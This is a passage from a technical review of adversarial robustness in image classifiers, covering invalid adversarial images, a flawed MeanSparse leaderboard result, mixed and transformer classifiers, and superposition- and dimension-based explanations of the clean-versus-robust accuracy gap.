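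Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of all 2,629 test images that the best network got wrong, choosing one of the ten classes for each and rating their confidence as low or high. The three people then did the same for the unaltered versions.

People got about 64% of the attacked pictures right on average, and GPT-4 got 44%. Accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, and each of the three people lost at least 21%. The panel counted a picture as valid if at least two of its four members chose the right class, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were invalid.

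In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the picture look like the wrong animal or vehicle. The rest were too unclear to show any class.

Faint patterns that mean nothing to a person are enough to fool an undefended network. A robust network is unaffected by many of these patterns, so the attack has to change the edges and textures that people also use. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which examples made on undefended networks fooled people only when they had very little time to look, while examples made on robust networks fooled them more easily. Invalid images should therefore be more common in tests of good defences than in tests of poor ones, and they probably explain little of the 2017 gap.

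### How much of the gap they explain

Of the 10,000 test pictures, the network gets 632 wrong without any attack and another 1,997 wrong under attack. Only the second group makes up the 20.0-point gap. If all 727 invalid images are in that group, they account for 7.3 points and leave 12.7 unexplained. If 632 of them are in the first group instead, the remaining 95 account for 1.0 point. If they are spread across the two groups in proportion to size, they account for 5.5 points. The true figure is probably in the upper part of this range, because an attacker has no reason to alter a picture that the network already gets wrong.

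Even 7.3 points may be an overestimate. AutoAttack needs only one altered version of a picture that fools the network, and the version it finds may be invalid even though a milder one would have fooled the network and still shown the picture's class. The network would then still fail on that picture under a rule that allowed only valid changes. Nobody tested for this, so the study shows how many of the successful attacks were invalid, but not how many pictures the network would survive under such a rule.

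The panel could also have missed invalid images. Four people guessing at random among ten classes would give at least two right answers about 5% of the time. If an image looks equally like a horse and a dog, and each person picks one of the two at random, they would give at least two right answers 69% of the time. The rule therefore passes many ambiguous images. Conversely, some of the 727 may have been hard to recognise before the attack, since CIFAR-10 images are tiny and the panel also made mistakes on the originals.

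Bartoldson et al. acknowledge that three colleagues who knew the dataset and the purpose of the study are a very small sample. They put some of the pictures online as a quiz so that others could check the estimate. A larger panel of outsiders might well change the count by a hundred pictures or more, but the count would have to nearly triple to explain the whole gap.

### Two figures near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how people would do on the full test. They assumed that people would recognise all 7,371 pictures on which the attack had failed, and added the average number that people got right among the others. The result, 90.46%, is close to the plateau of 89.8%, which they take as support for the scaling law.

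The closeness of the plateau and the human figure seems to be weaker evidence than it looks. The plateau moves by three points depending on the version of the formula. The human figure comes from pictures altered to fool one particular network, not people. An attack designed to confuse people within the same budget could make more pictures invalid, so 90% isn't a measured limit of human robustness. The two numbers may be close because both reflect pictures that an attacker can make invalid within the budget, but they could also be close by chance.

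Removing the 727 invalid images from the test raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend scoring networks this way, or designing attacks that can produce only valid images. The first proposal is difficult in practice because the attack changes images differently for each network, so somebody would have to judge the new images again.

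Invalid images can also appear during training. In one example, the ten-step attack used for training changed an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the training label was still "horse". If this happens often, adversarial training is partly teaching the network wrong labels, which might contribute to its lower clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues describe this result as preliminary and did not measure how often it happens.

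A limit on pixel changes also excludes many changes that leave the class clear. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* mentions earlier work that brought the accuracy of convolutional networks below 10% by shifting the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 pictures while keeping their brightness. A classifier with no gap at 8/255 could still fail on such pictures.

### The 75.28% that did not hold

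In 2026 Bunzel listed a still higher score, 75.28%, as the best on CIFAR-10. It belongs to MeanSparse, a method that adds an extra operation to a network after adversarial training. For an internal value a that averages μ over the training pictures, the operation is

a → μ if |a − μ| ≤ T, and a otherwise

The added operation removes small variations around the average, on the theory that they contribute little to the right answer but contain much of the attacker's change. It hardly affects clean accuracy.

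But the operation is also flat wherever a is within T of μ, so its gradient there is zero. Rounding creates the same difficulty for an attacker, who can get around it in both cases with the same approximate gradient. RobustBench reports the results of this attack for three networks with MeanSparse, two trained on CIFAR-10 and one on its CIFAR-100 leaderboard.

| Network and test | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, approximate gradient |
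|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All three networks were slightly less robust with the addition than without it. The apparent improvement of one to two points came from the attack's useless gradients. Bunzel's comparison uses the leaderboard's AutoAttack column, which still shows the higher figures. The best ImageNet score in that comparison, 62.12%, also belongs to a MeanSparse network and may be too high for the same reason.

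### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

Other developers tried to win back clean accuracy by running two classifiers on every picture. In the simplest form, the system averages their probabilities, with a weight w on the robust one:

p(c|x) = w · p_robust(c|x) + (1 − w) · p_ordinary(c|x)

Suppose w is 0.6. Given an unaltered photograph of a cat, the robust network assigns 50% to "dog" and 40% to "cat", so it misclassifies the image, while the ordinary network assigns 99% to "cat". The mixture assigns 64% to "cat" and 30% to "dog", so it classifies the image correctly.

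Under attack, the ordinary network may give "dog" 100%. If the robust network still gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 5%, the mixture is right by 54% to 43%. If the robust network instead gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 20%, the mixture is wrong, although the robust network alone would have been right. When the ordinary network is completely fooled, the robust network's lead must exceed (1 − w)/w, or two thirds in this example. The method therefore works well only if the robust network is much more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on ordinary pictures. Some versions rescale the robust network's outputs to increase this difference in confidence.

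The RobustBench leaderboards include two such systems, MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing. Each combines an ordinary ResNet-152 with a robust WideResNet-70-16. The table compares them with the adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 of Wang, Pang and colleagues, which is similar to the robust network in each mixture but not necessarily the same one.

| System | CIFAR-10: clean / robust | Gap | CIFAR-100: clean / robust | Gap |
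|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 93.25% / 70.69% | 22.6 points | 75.22% / 42.66% | 32.6 points |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% / 69.71% | 25.5 points | 83.08% / 41.80% | 41.3 points |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% / 68.06% | 27.2 points | 85.21% / 38.72% | 46.5 points |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gains nearly eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. Many users would accept that trade, but it widens the gap between clean and robust accuracy by almost nine points. Mixing has this effect because the extra pictures it classifies correctly are ones that only the ordinary network gets right, and an attacker can reverse nearly all of those gains by fooling that network.

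### Vision transformers

All the CIFAR-10 records up to 2024 were set by WideResNets, which are convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into small patches and learns how strongly each patch should influence the others. Vision transformers need a lot of training data and had done poorly on small datasets.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained vision transformers with TRADES on 50 million generated images. Their largest model, ViT-L/2, reached 95.76% accuracy on clean images and 74.97% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack score appears to be the highest published at 8/255 that still stands, although the leaderboard does not list it and nobody seems to have published an independent re-test.

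Much of the result came from longer training. A smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, scored 71.31% after 2,000 passes through the data and 72.52% after 6,000. The larger one scored 72.17% after 2,000 and 74.97% after 10,000. Architecture also helped. ViT-B/2 was slightly more robust than a WideResNet-70-16 and used little more than half the computation per image. This somewhat supports the view that the scaling law's constants depend on the architecture.

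In another experiment, Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated pictures in the training data. Trained only on the original CIFAR-10 pictures, ViT-B/2 had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% under PGD. With nine generated pictures for every original one, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. Both rose by about 17 points, so the gap stayed at just over 20. By contrast, generated pictures had narrowed the gap by about five points for the WideResNets of Rebuffi and colleagues. The transformer evidently overfitted badly without generated pictures, and adding them fixed this for both ordinary and attacked pictures.

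### The gap on one scale

Many of the early results came from weaker attacks. RobustBench has since tested several of the older networks with AutoAttack, so they can be compared with recent ones. The accuracy of TRADES, for example, falls from 56.4% under its developers' longest attack to 53.1% under AutoAttack. The first six rows of the table are from the RobustBench leaderboard, and the last is from Wu and colleagues.

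| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.1 points |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 31.8 points |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 30.2 points |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | 25.7 points |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 22.6 points |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0 points |
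| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% | 20.8 points |

The gap between clean and robust accuracy more than halved in seven years, then widened slightly because the transformer improved more on clean images than on attacked ones. It also widened on CIFAR-100, from 32.6 points for the best WideResNet to 38.4 for the transformer. The transformer reached 82.45% clean accuracy, seven points higher than the WideResNet, and 44.07% robust accuracy, just over one point higher.

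These scores also depend on training that few developers can afford. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) trains a ResNet-18 with a fast method that uses a fraction of the compute of multi-step adversarial training. Networks trained with such methods can suddenly lose their robustness partway through training. This happened in half of the runs without the paper's remedy and in none of the four runs with it. The network averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. A well-known fast method from 2020 scores 43.21% on the leaderboard with a network of about the same size, so fast training has improved too, but it remains some 25 points behind the best result.

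*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports training a very large transformer on DataComp-1B, a huge collection of web images, and beating the previous ℓ∞ record on ImageNet by 11.4 points. The leading leaderboard score had been just under 60%, so the new one would be about 71%. The network also beat earlier records for ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes by 14.2 and 12.9 points. Bunzel's comparison appears to leave this network out, as the best ImageNet model there scores almost nine points lower.

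### What the defences cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel's comparison is still the broadest estimate of how much robustness lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, but its 94 proxies (models matched only to a related design) are spread very unevenly across the four tests. All figures in the table except the counts are percentages or percentage points.

| Test and budget | Mean clean / robust accuracy | Matched models (proxies) | Clean-accuracy cost, all matches | Clean-accuracy cost, exact matches | Mean clean accuracy, ten most robust |
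|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.49 / 53.44 | 96 (55) | 7.59 | 7.92 | 93.65 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.79 / 76.36 | 20 (11) | 3.50 | 4.04 | 93.80 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.61 / 32.12 | 38 (28) | 17.47 | 13.96 | 74.87 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.12 / 46.69 | 30 (0) | 8.52 | 8.52 | 77.94 |

The ImageNet estimate is the most reliable because every match is exact. The CIFAR-100 estimate is the least reliable because nearly three quarters of its matches are proxies. Excluding them lowers the estimate by 3.5 points, although the ten remaining models may also differ from the others in quality.

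Using a smaller undefended network as a proxy can hide the accuracy lost by defending a larger one. Bunzel compares the defended WideResNet-70-16 with the much smaller, undefended WideResNet-40-8, whose ordinary accuracy is 95.34%. One network defended against ℓ2 attacks therefore appears 0.17 points more accurate than its undefended counterpart, but a properly trained undefended WideResNet-70-16 would probably have been more accurate than both.

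The averages describe the field's history better than its current state. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models have robust accuracy below 2%, and the mean is 53.44%, compared with a median of about 57%. The average clean accuracy of defended models also rose between 2020 and 2024, from 84.6% to 91.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.3% to 77.4% on ImageNet.

The transformer of Wu and colleagues is within a quarter of a point of the 96.0% clean accuracy that an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches on CIFAR-10. It is still 3.7 points below the best undefended model, and an undefended transformer trained on the same generated images might exceed 96%. The loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 has nevertheless become small, but when an attacker can alter the images, the network misclassifies more than a fifth of those it would otherwise get right.

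## 2025 onwards: explanations from internal geometry

Even with larger networks, better methods and hundreds of millions of generated pictures, classifiers are still about 20 points less accurate under attack on CIFAR-10. Most explanations so far attribute this gap to the pictures, the number of them, or the training method. Since 2025, researchers have also looked for the cause in the geometry of the trained network. One explanation is that the network stores too many features in too few dimensions. Another is that it confidently assigns far too much of the space of possible pictures to each class.

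### More features than dimensions

Each layer of a network turns a picture into a list of m numbers, where m is the layer's number of dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how a layer can represent more than m features. They use "feature" to mean a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout, that the layer represents as a direction. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the layer's output is h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. Only m directions can all be at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m. Superposition means using these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more than m features.

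The next layer can read off the strength of feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

The sum is the interference from other features. It stays small while few features are active at once, and the network can remove small values with a threshold. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The network can store more features when they are rare because they seldom interfere with each other.

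Suppose a layer stores 402 features in 201 dimensions, and each pair of feature directions overlaps by 0.05, some positively and some negatively. An ordinary picture activates ten of the features at full strength. Interference then shifts the reading of an absent feature by about 0.16 in a typical case and by 0.5 at most, so a threshold of 0.5 removes it. Now suppose an attacker changes every feature by 0.05, raising those that overlap positively with the absent one and lowering those that overlap negatively. Each of the 401 other features adds 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, to the absent feature's reading, for a total of about 1.0, so the network treats that feature as fully present.

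This is the linearity argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, with overlaps between features in place of weights on pixels. The attacker's gain depends on how the budget is measured. If the directions were at right angles, changing each feature by 0.05 would raise the reading by only 0.05, so the overlaps multiply the attacker's effect by 21. If the budget instead limits the combined ℓ2 size of the feature changes, the overlaps multiply the effect by only 1.4. Neither number applies directly to photographs, because real budgets limit changes to pixels rather than features.

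### Changing superposition in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues had found only preliminary evidence of a link with adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis tested it on small networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions and then try to reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Researchers trained 30 networks with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, on data of different sparsity, from every feature always being present to each being present a tenth of the time. To measure superposition, they estimated the number of features per dimension by dividing the sum of the squared weights by the number of dimensions. Each feature that the network has learned gets a direction of length close to 1, so it adds about 1 to that sum. Their attack took one gradient step to increase the reconstruction error, changing the input by 10% of its average size.

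Networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable. When Gorton and Lewis repeated the test with the attack from the 2022 paper, the correlation was about 0.99. With their own attack, the clear exception was that vulnerability dropped when networks stored features as opposite pairs, probably because each feature then overlaps with only one other, leaving the attacker few overlaps to combine. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some patterns of overlap are safer than others, even with the same number of features per dimension.

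At the same sparsity, adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks compared in detail, the average overlap was twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

Sparsity is an imperfect way to control superposition because it also changes the data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have worked against their result, since sparse inputs give the attacker fewer options. The adversarially trained networks followed the same trend even though their data stayed the same. The single-step attack is another weakness. Training and testing with single-step attacks can make a network look robust when it isn't, although this risk is probably smaller in a network this shallow.

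### Attacks that follow the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, moved from reconstruction to classification. Their inputs contain evidence for k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence in total. A linear network squeezes the input into m dimensions, fewer than k, and computes the class scores from those. Let W be the weights of the first layer and w_c the direction from which the network reads the score of class c. The ℓ2 change that most raises the score of a wrong class t against that of the true class s is proportional to

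Wᵀ (w_t − w_s)

Because of overlaps, this change alters the evidence for other classes as well as for s and t. The effect on each of the other classes depends on how well its direction lines up with w_t − w_s. Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with the changes that PGD found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for random ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

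The agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. The formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients, so the formula and PGD should agree in any linear network, whether or not its features overlap.

Removing the superposition, by giving the network as many dimensions as classes, is a better test. The network then kept its class directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no change that fooled it without also changing the right answer. Adding classes without adding dimensions made it more vulnerable. At one fixed attack budget, robust accuracy in two dimensions fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. A five-dimensional network with the same ratio of four classes per dimension did better, but its robust accuracy was still only 33.5%.

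The account also gives a reason why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all of a layer's directions together doesn't change how they overlap, so it doesn't change the best attack. Two networks with the same pattern of overlaps therefore have the same weaknesses, even if their weights look quite different. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with seven classes in two dimensions, varying how the inputs were correlated. With independent inputs, each training run arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs tended to be active in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours tended to be active together, the runs produced nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

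This could explain why Szegedy and colleagues found that attacks transfer between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset, since both halves have the same correlations. It is also compatible with the theory that networks share non-robust features. Under superposition, however, two networks could learn the same features and still have different weaknesses if they arranged those features differently.

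### Vision transformers

To test the idea on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they calculated how much it raised or lowered each class's score. Leaving out the true class and the target, they correlated these changes with the overlaps between the class directions and w_t − w_s. In one example, an attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, as the overlaps predicted.

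The table gives their results at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. The gap is the difference between the two accuracies.

| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation of attack with overlaps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 46.1 points |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 65.3 points |
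| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.1 points |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 75.3 points |

The correlation is strongest where the overlaps are largest, as the account predicts, but part of this follows from the small number of dimensions. With two dimensions, all ten scores depend on only two numbers. A successful attack has to move those numbers towards the target class and away from the true one, which leaves the other eight scores little freedom to vary.

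The accuracy under attack is more of a problem for the theory. Stevinson and colleagues point out that it stays low at every width, while accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures rises with clean accuracy. They conclude that the vulnerability doesn't come from a general lack of capacity. But although the average overlap fell by four fifths, accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 points. Overlaps between classes in the last layer affect which scores an attack changes, but they evidently aren't the main reason it succeeds. The main reason could still be interference in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't change.

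A narrow layer isn't necessary for the effect. When Stevinson and colleagues removed it and trained with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions the network used fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and that it may be a secondary cause in networks with spare capacity. The toy network results support the sufficiency claim well. The transformer results show only that overlaps shape attacks on photographs.

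### Measuring superposition in larger networks

Nobody knows all the features in an ordinary image classifier, so researchers can't count them directly. Instead, they use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs a layer's output from a few of them at a time. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of ResNet18, a small ImageNet classifier. One version was trained normally, and the others adversarially with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of directions per reconstruction, the autoencoders had lower error on the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other cause.

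An autoencoder may reconstruct a robust network's layer more accurately because fewer features are active at a time, even if the network has no less superposition. Suppose eight features are active on every picture in one network and sixteen equally strong ones in another, with all the directions at right angles, so that neither network has any superposition. An autoencoder limited to eight directions can reconstruct the first network's layer perfectly but misses half of the variation in the second. Adversarial training could produce this kind of difference because it teaches a network to ignore many faint patterns.

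Gorton and Lewis also counted the dictionary features active in the last block of an ordinary ResNet18. On average, 126 were active for clean pictures, 128 under a single-step attack and 351 under PGD. The increase under PGD would be expected if strong attacks work by activating many interfering features. It could also mean that PGD pushes the layer's output into a region that the autoencoder was not trained on and describes badly.

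Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders differently and got a less tidy answer. They calculate the share pᵢ of the total activation that belongs to each dictionary feature, and from these shares an effective number of features:

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

Four features with equal shares give F = 4, but if one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is only 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer gives the amount of superposition. A value above 1 means that features must interfere. In toy networks, where the true value is known, the measure had a 0.94 correlation with the true value.

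Bereska and colleagues found that whether adversarial training increased or reduced superposition depended on the task and the network's capacity. If superposition caused the vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. Adversarially trained networks had fewer effective features than ordinary ones on harder tasks or when the networks were smaller, but on simple tasks with plenty of capacity they had more and were also more robust. The pattern held for several kinds of network, including ResNet-18, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

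The ResNet18 results of Gorton and Lewis fit this pattern, since ImageNet is a hard task for such a small network. The results on easy tasks don't fit the simple version of their hypothesis. A defender could reply that extra features do no harm until they outnumber the neurons, or that the arrangement of the overlaps matters more than their number. Either reply might be right, but either would make the hypothesis harder to test. In September 2026 the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) still listed superposition as a proposed explanation for adversarial vulnerability.

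### How much of picture space a class takes up

Salvatore and colleagues leave the inner layers aside and ask which pictures a network confidently assigns to a class. For class c, this is the set of all x, with colour values between 0 and 1, for which

p(c|x) > 0.9

To sample the set, they start from random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the probability of class c, until the probability passes 0.9. They then measure how the samples vary. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the samples' principal directions, the participation ratio is

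(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

The participation ratio of CIFAR-10 images can range from 1, when all the variation is along one line, to 3,072, when the variance is equal in every direction. If the variance is 1 in ten directions and 0.001 in the other 3,062, the ratio is about 17.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 for an undefended network, about 250 for the most robust networks, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. The difference was also large on ImageNet, where an undefended ResNet-50 had a ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, and photographs of one class had about 20. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. Its ratio was above 135,000 for "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a string of random letters.

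To connect dimension with vulnerability, they treat the set as a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among pictures with D colour values. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max( 0, √(d/6) − R )²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, because two random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. For D = 3,072 and d = 20, it is 3,052/6, or about 509. For d = 3,060 it is 12/6, or 2. A set with few dimensions is therefore about as far away as another random picture, while one with nearly all of them could be very close.

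The second term, which covers the directions in which the ellipsoid extends but not far enough, weakens this a little. In the paper's simulation of full-dimensional ellipsoids, the squared distance was about 50, or a distance of about 7. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move a picture by at most 1.74. The toy model shows that a high dimension brings the set much closer, but not that the attacker can reach it.

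### Does the dimension explain the vulnerability?

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the more robust ones had lower participation ratios and class sets that were further from random noise. Unlike the proofs about concentration of measure, which concern the data or the space of all pictures, this account concerns a property that training can change. But a correlation across 18 networks can't show which property causes which. Most of these networks differ in training data, size and method at once, and Salvatore and colleagues note that none was trained to have a low dimension.

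The link between distance and robustness is also nearly true by definition. A network is robust on a photograph of a dog if every picture it would classify as anything else is further away than the budget. If a network has higher robust accuracy, images should therefore be further from its class sets on average, whatever makes it robust.

The samples also don't show what a typical member of the set looks like, because a search that started somewhere else would have found other members. A million pictures of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the value for the undefended network. This suggests that the search barely had to change the noise before the network became confident. The samples do show that a small change can make the network confident about almost any noise picture. In a robust network, the search has to go further and the samples lose more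 of the noise they started with, so dimension and distance partly measure the same thing.

The threshold of 0.9 is also stricter for robust networks. Undefended networks are often at least 95% confident on test images, while robust ones are typically 60% to 70% confident on those they classify correctly. The set therefore leaves out most of the images that a robust network classifies correctly, which alone could make the set look smaller. The search was also harder to run on robust networks, where it sometimes needed added noise or momentum, and it failed for one class of the 73.71% network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

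In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, horse, dog and deer had the lowest ratios, at 140, 133 and 80. The search started from noise, but samples from these three classes looked like recognisable animals. Samples from classes with high ratios still looked like noise. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy, however, had a ratio of 3,016 for frogs, hardly lower than an undefended network's. A classifier can evidently become much more robust around real photographs before this ratio changes much.

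### What the two accounts predict about the gap

Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition lets a network act like a much larger one, and that a robust network would have to give up some of this advantage. If interference is the main cause of the gap, this would explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and it suggests that wider networks should have smaller gaps. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a layer that reads back every combination of active features with a single linear map needs a width that grows nearly with the square of their number. If PGD really activates 2.8 times as many features as a clean image, such a layer would have to be nearly eight times as wide to read them all back.

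The measured effect of size is smaller than this account implies. A much larger network added less than three points of robust accuracy in the experiments of Rebuffi and colleagues, and the scaling formula of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts a gain of only about four points from unlimited size. One possible explanation, suggested by Stevinson and colleagues, is that larger networks also learn more features and so remain just as crowded. In that case, width alone would never remove the interference, and a developer would have to control the arrangement of the features directly.

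Salvatore and colleagues predict that the gap will remain until networks' class sets are about as low-dimensional as real photographs. Even the best networks' class sets have about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for photographs. Lowering this ratio can't be the only goal, however, because a network could do that by learning to give low confidence to anything that looks like noise, and still mistake a slightly altered dog for a cat. The obvious experiment is to train a network for a low ratio without showing it any attacked images, then run AutoAttack on it.
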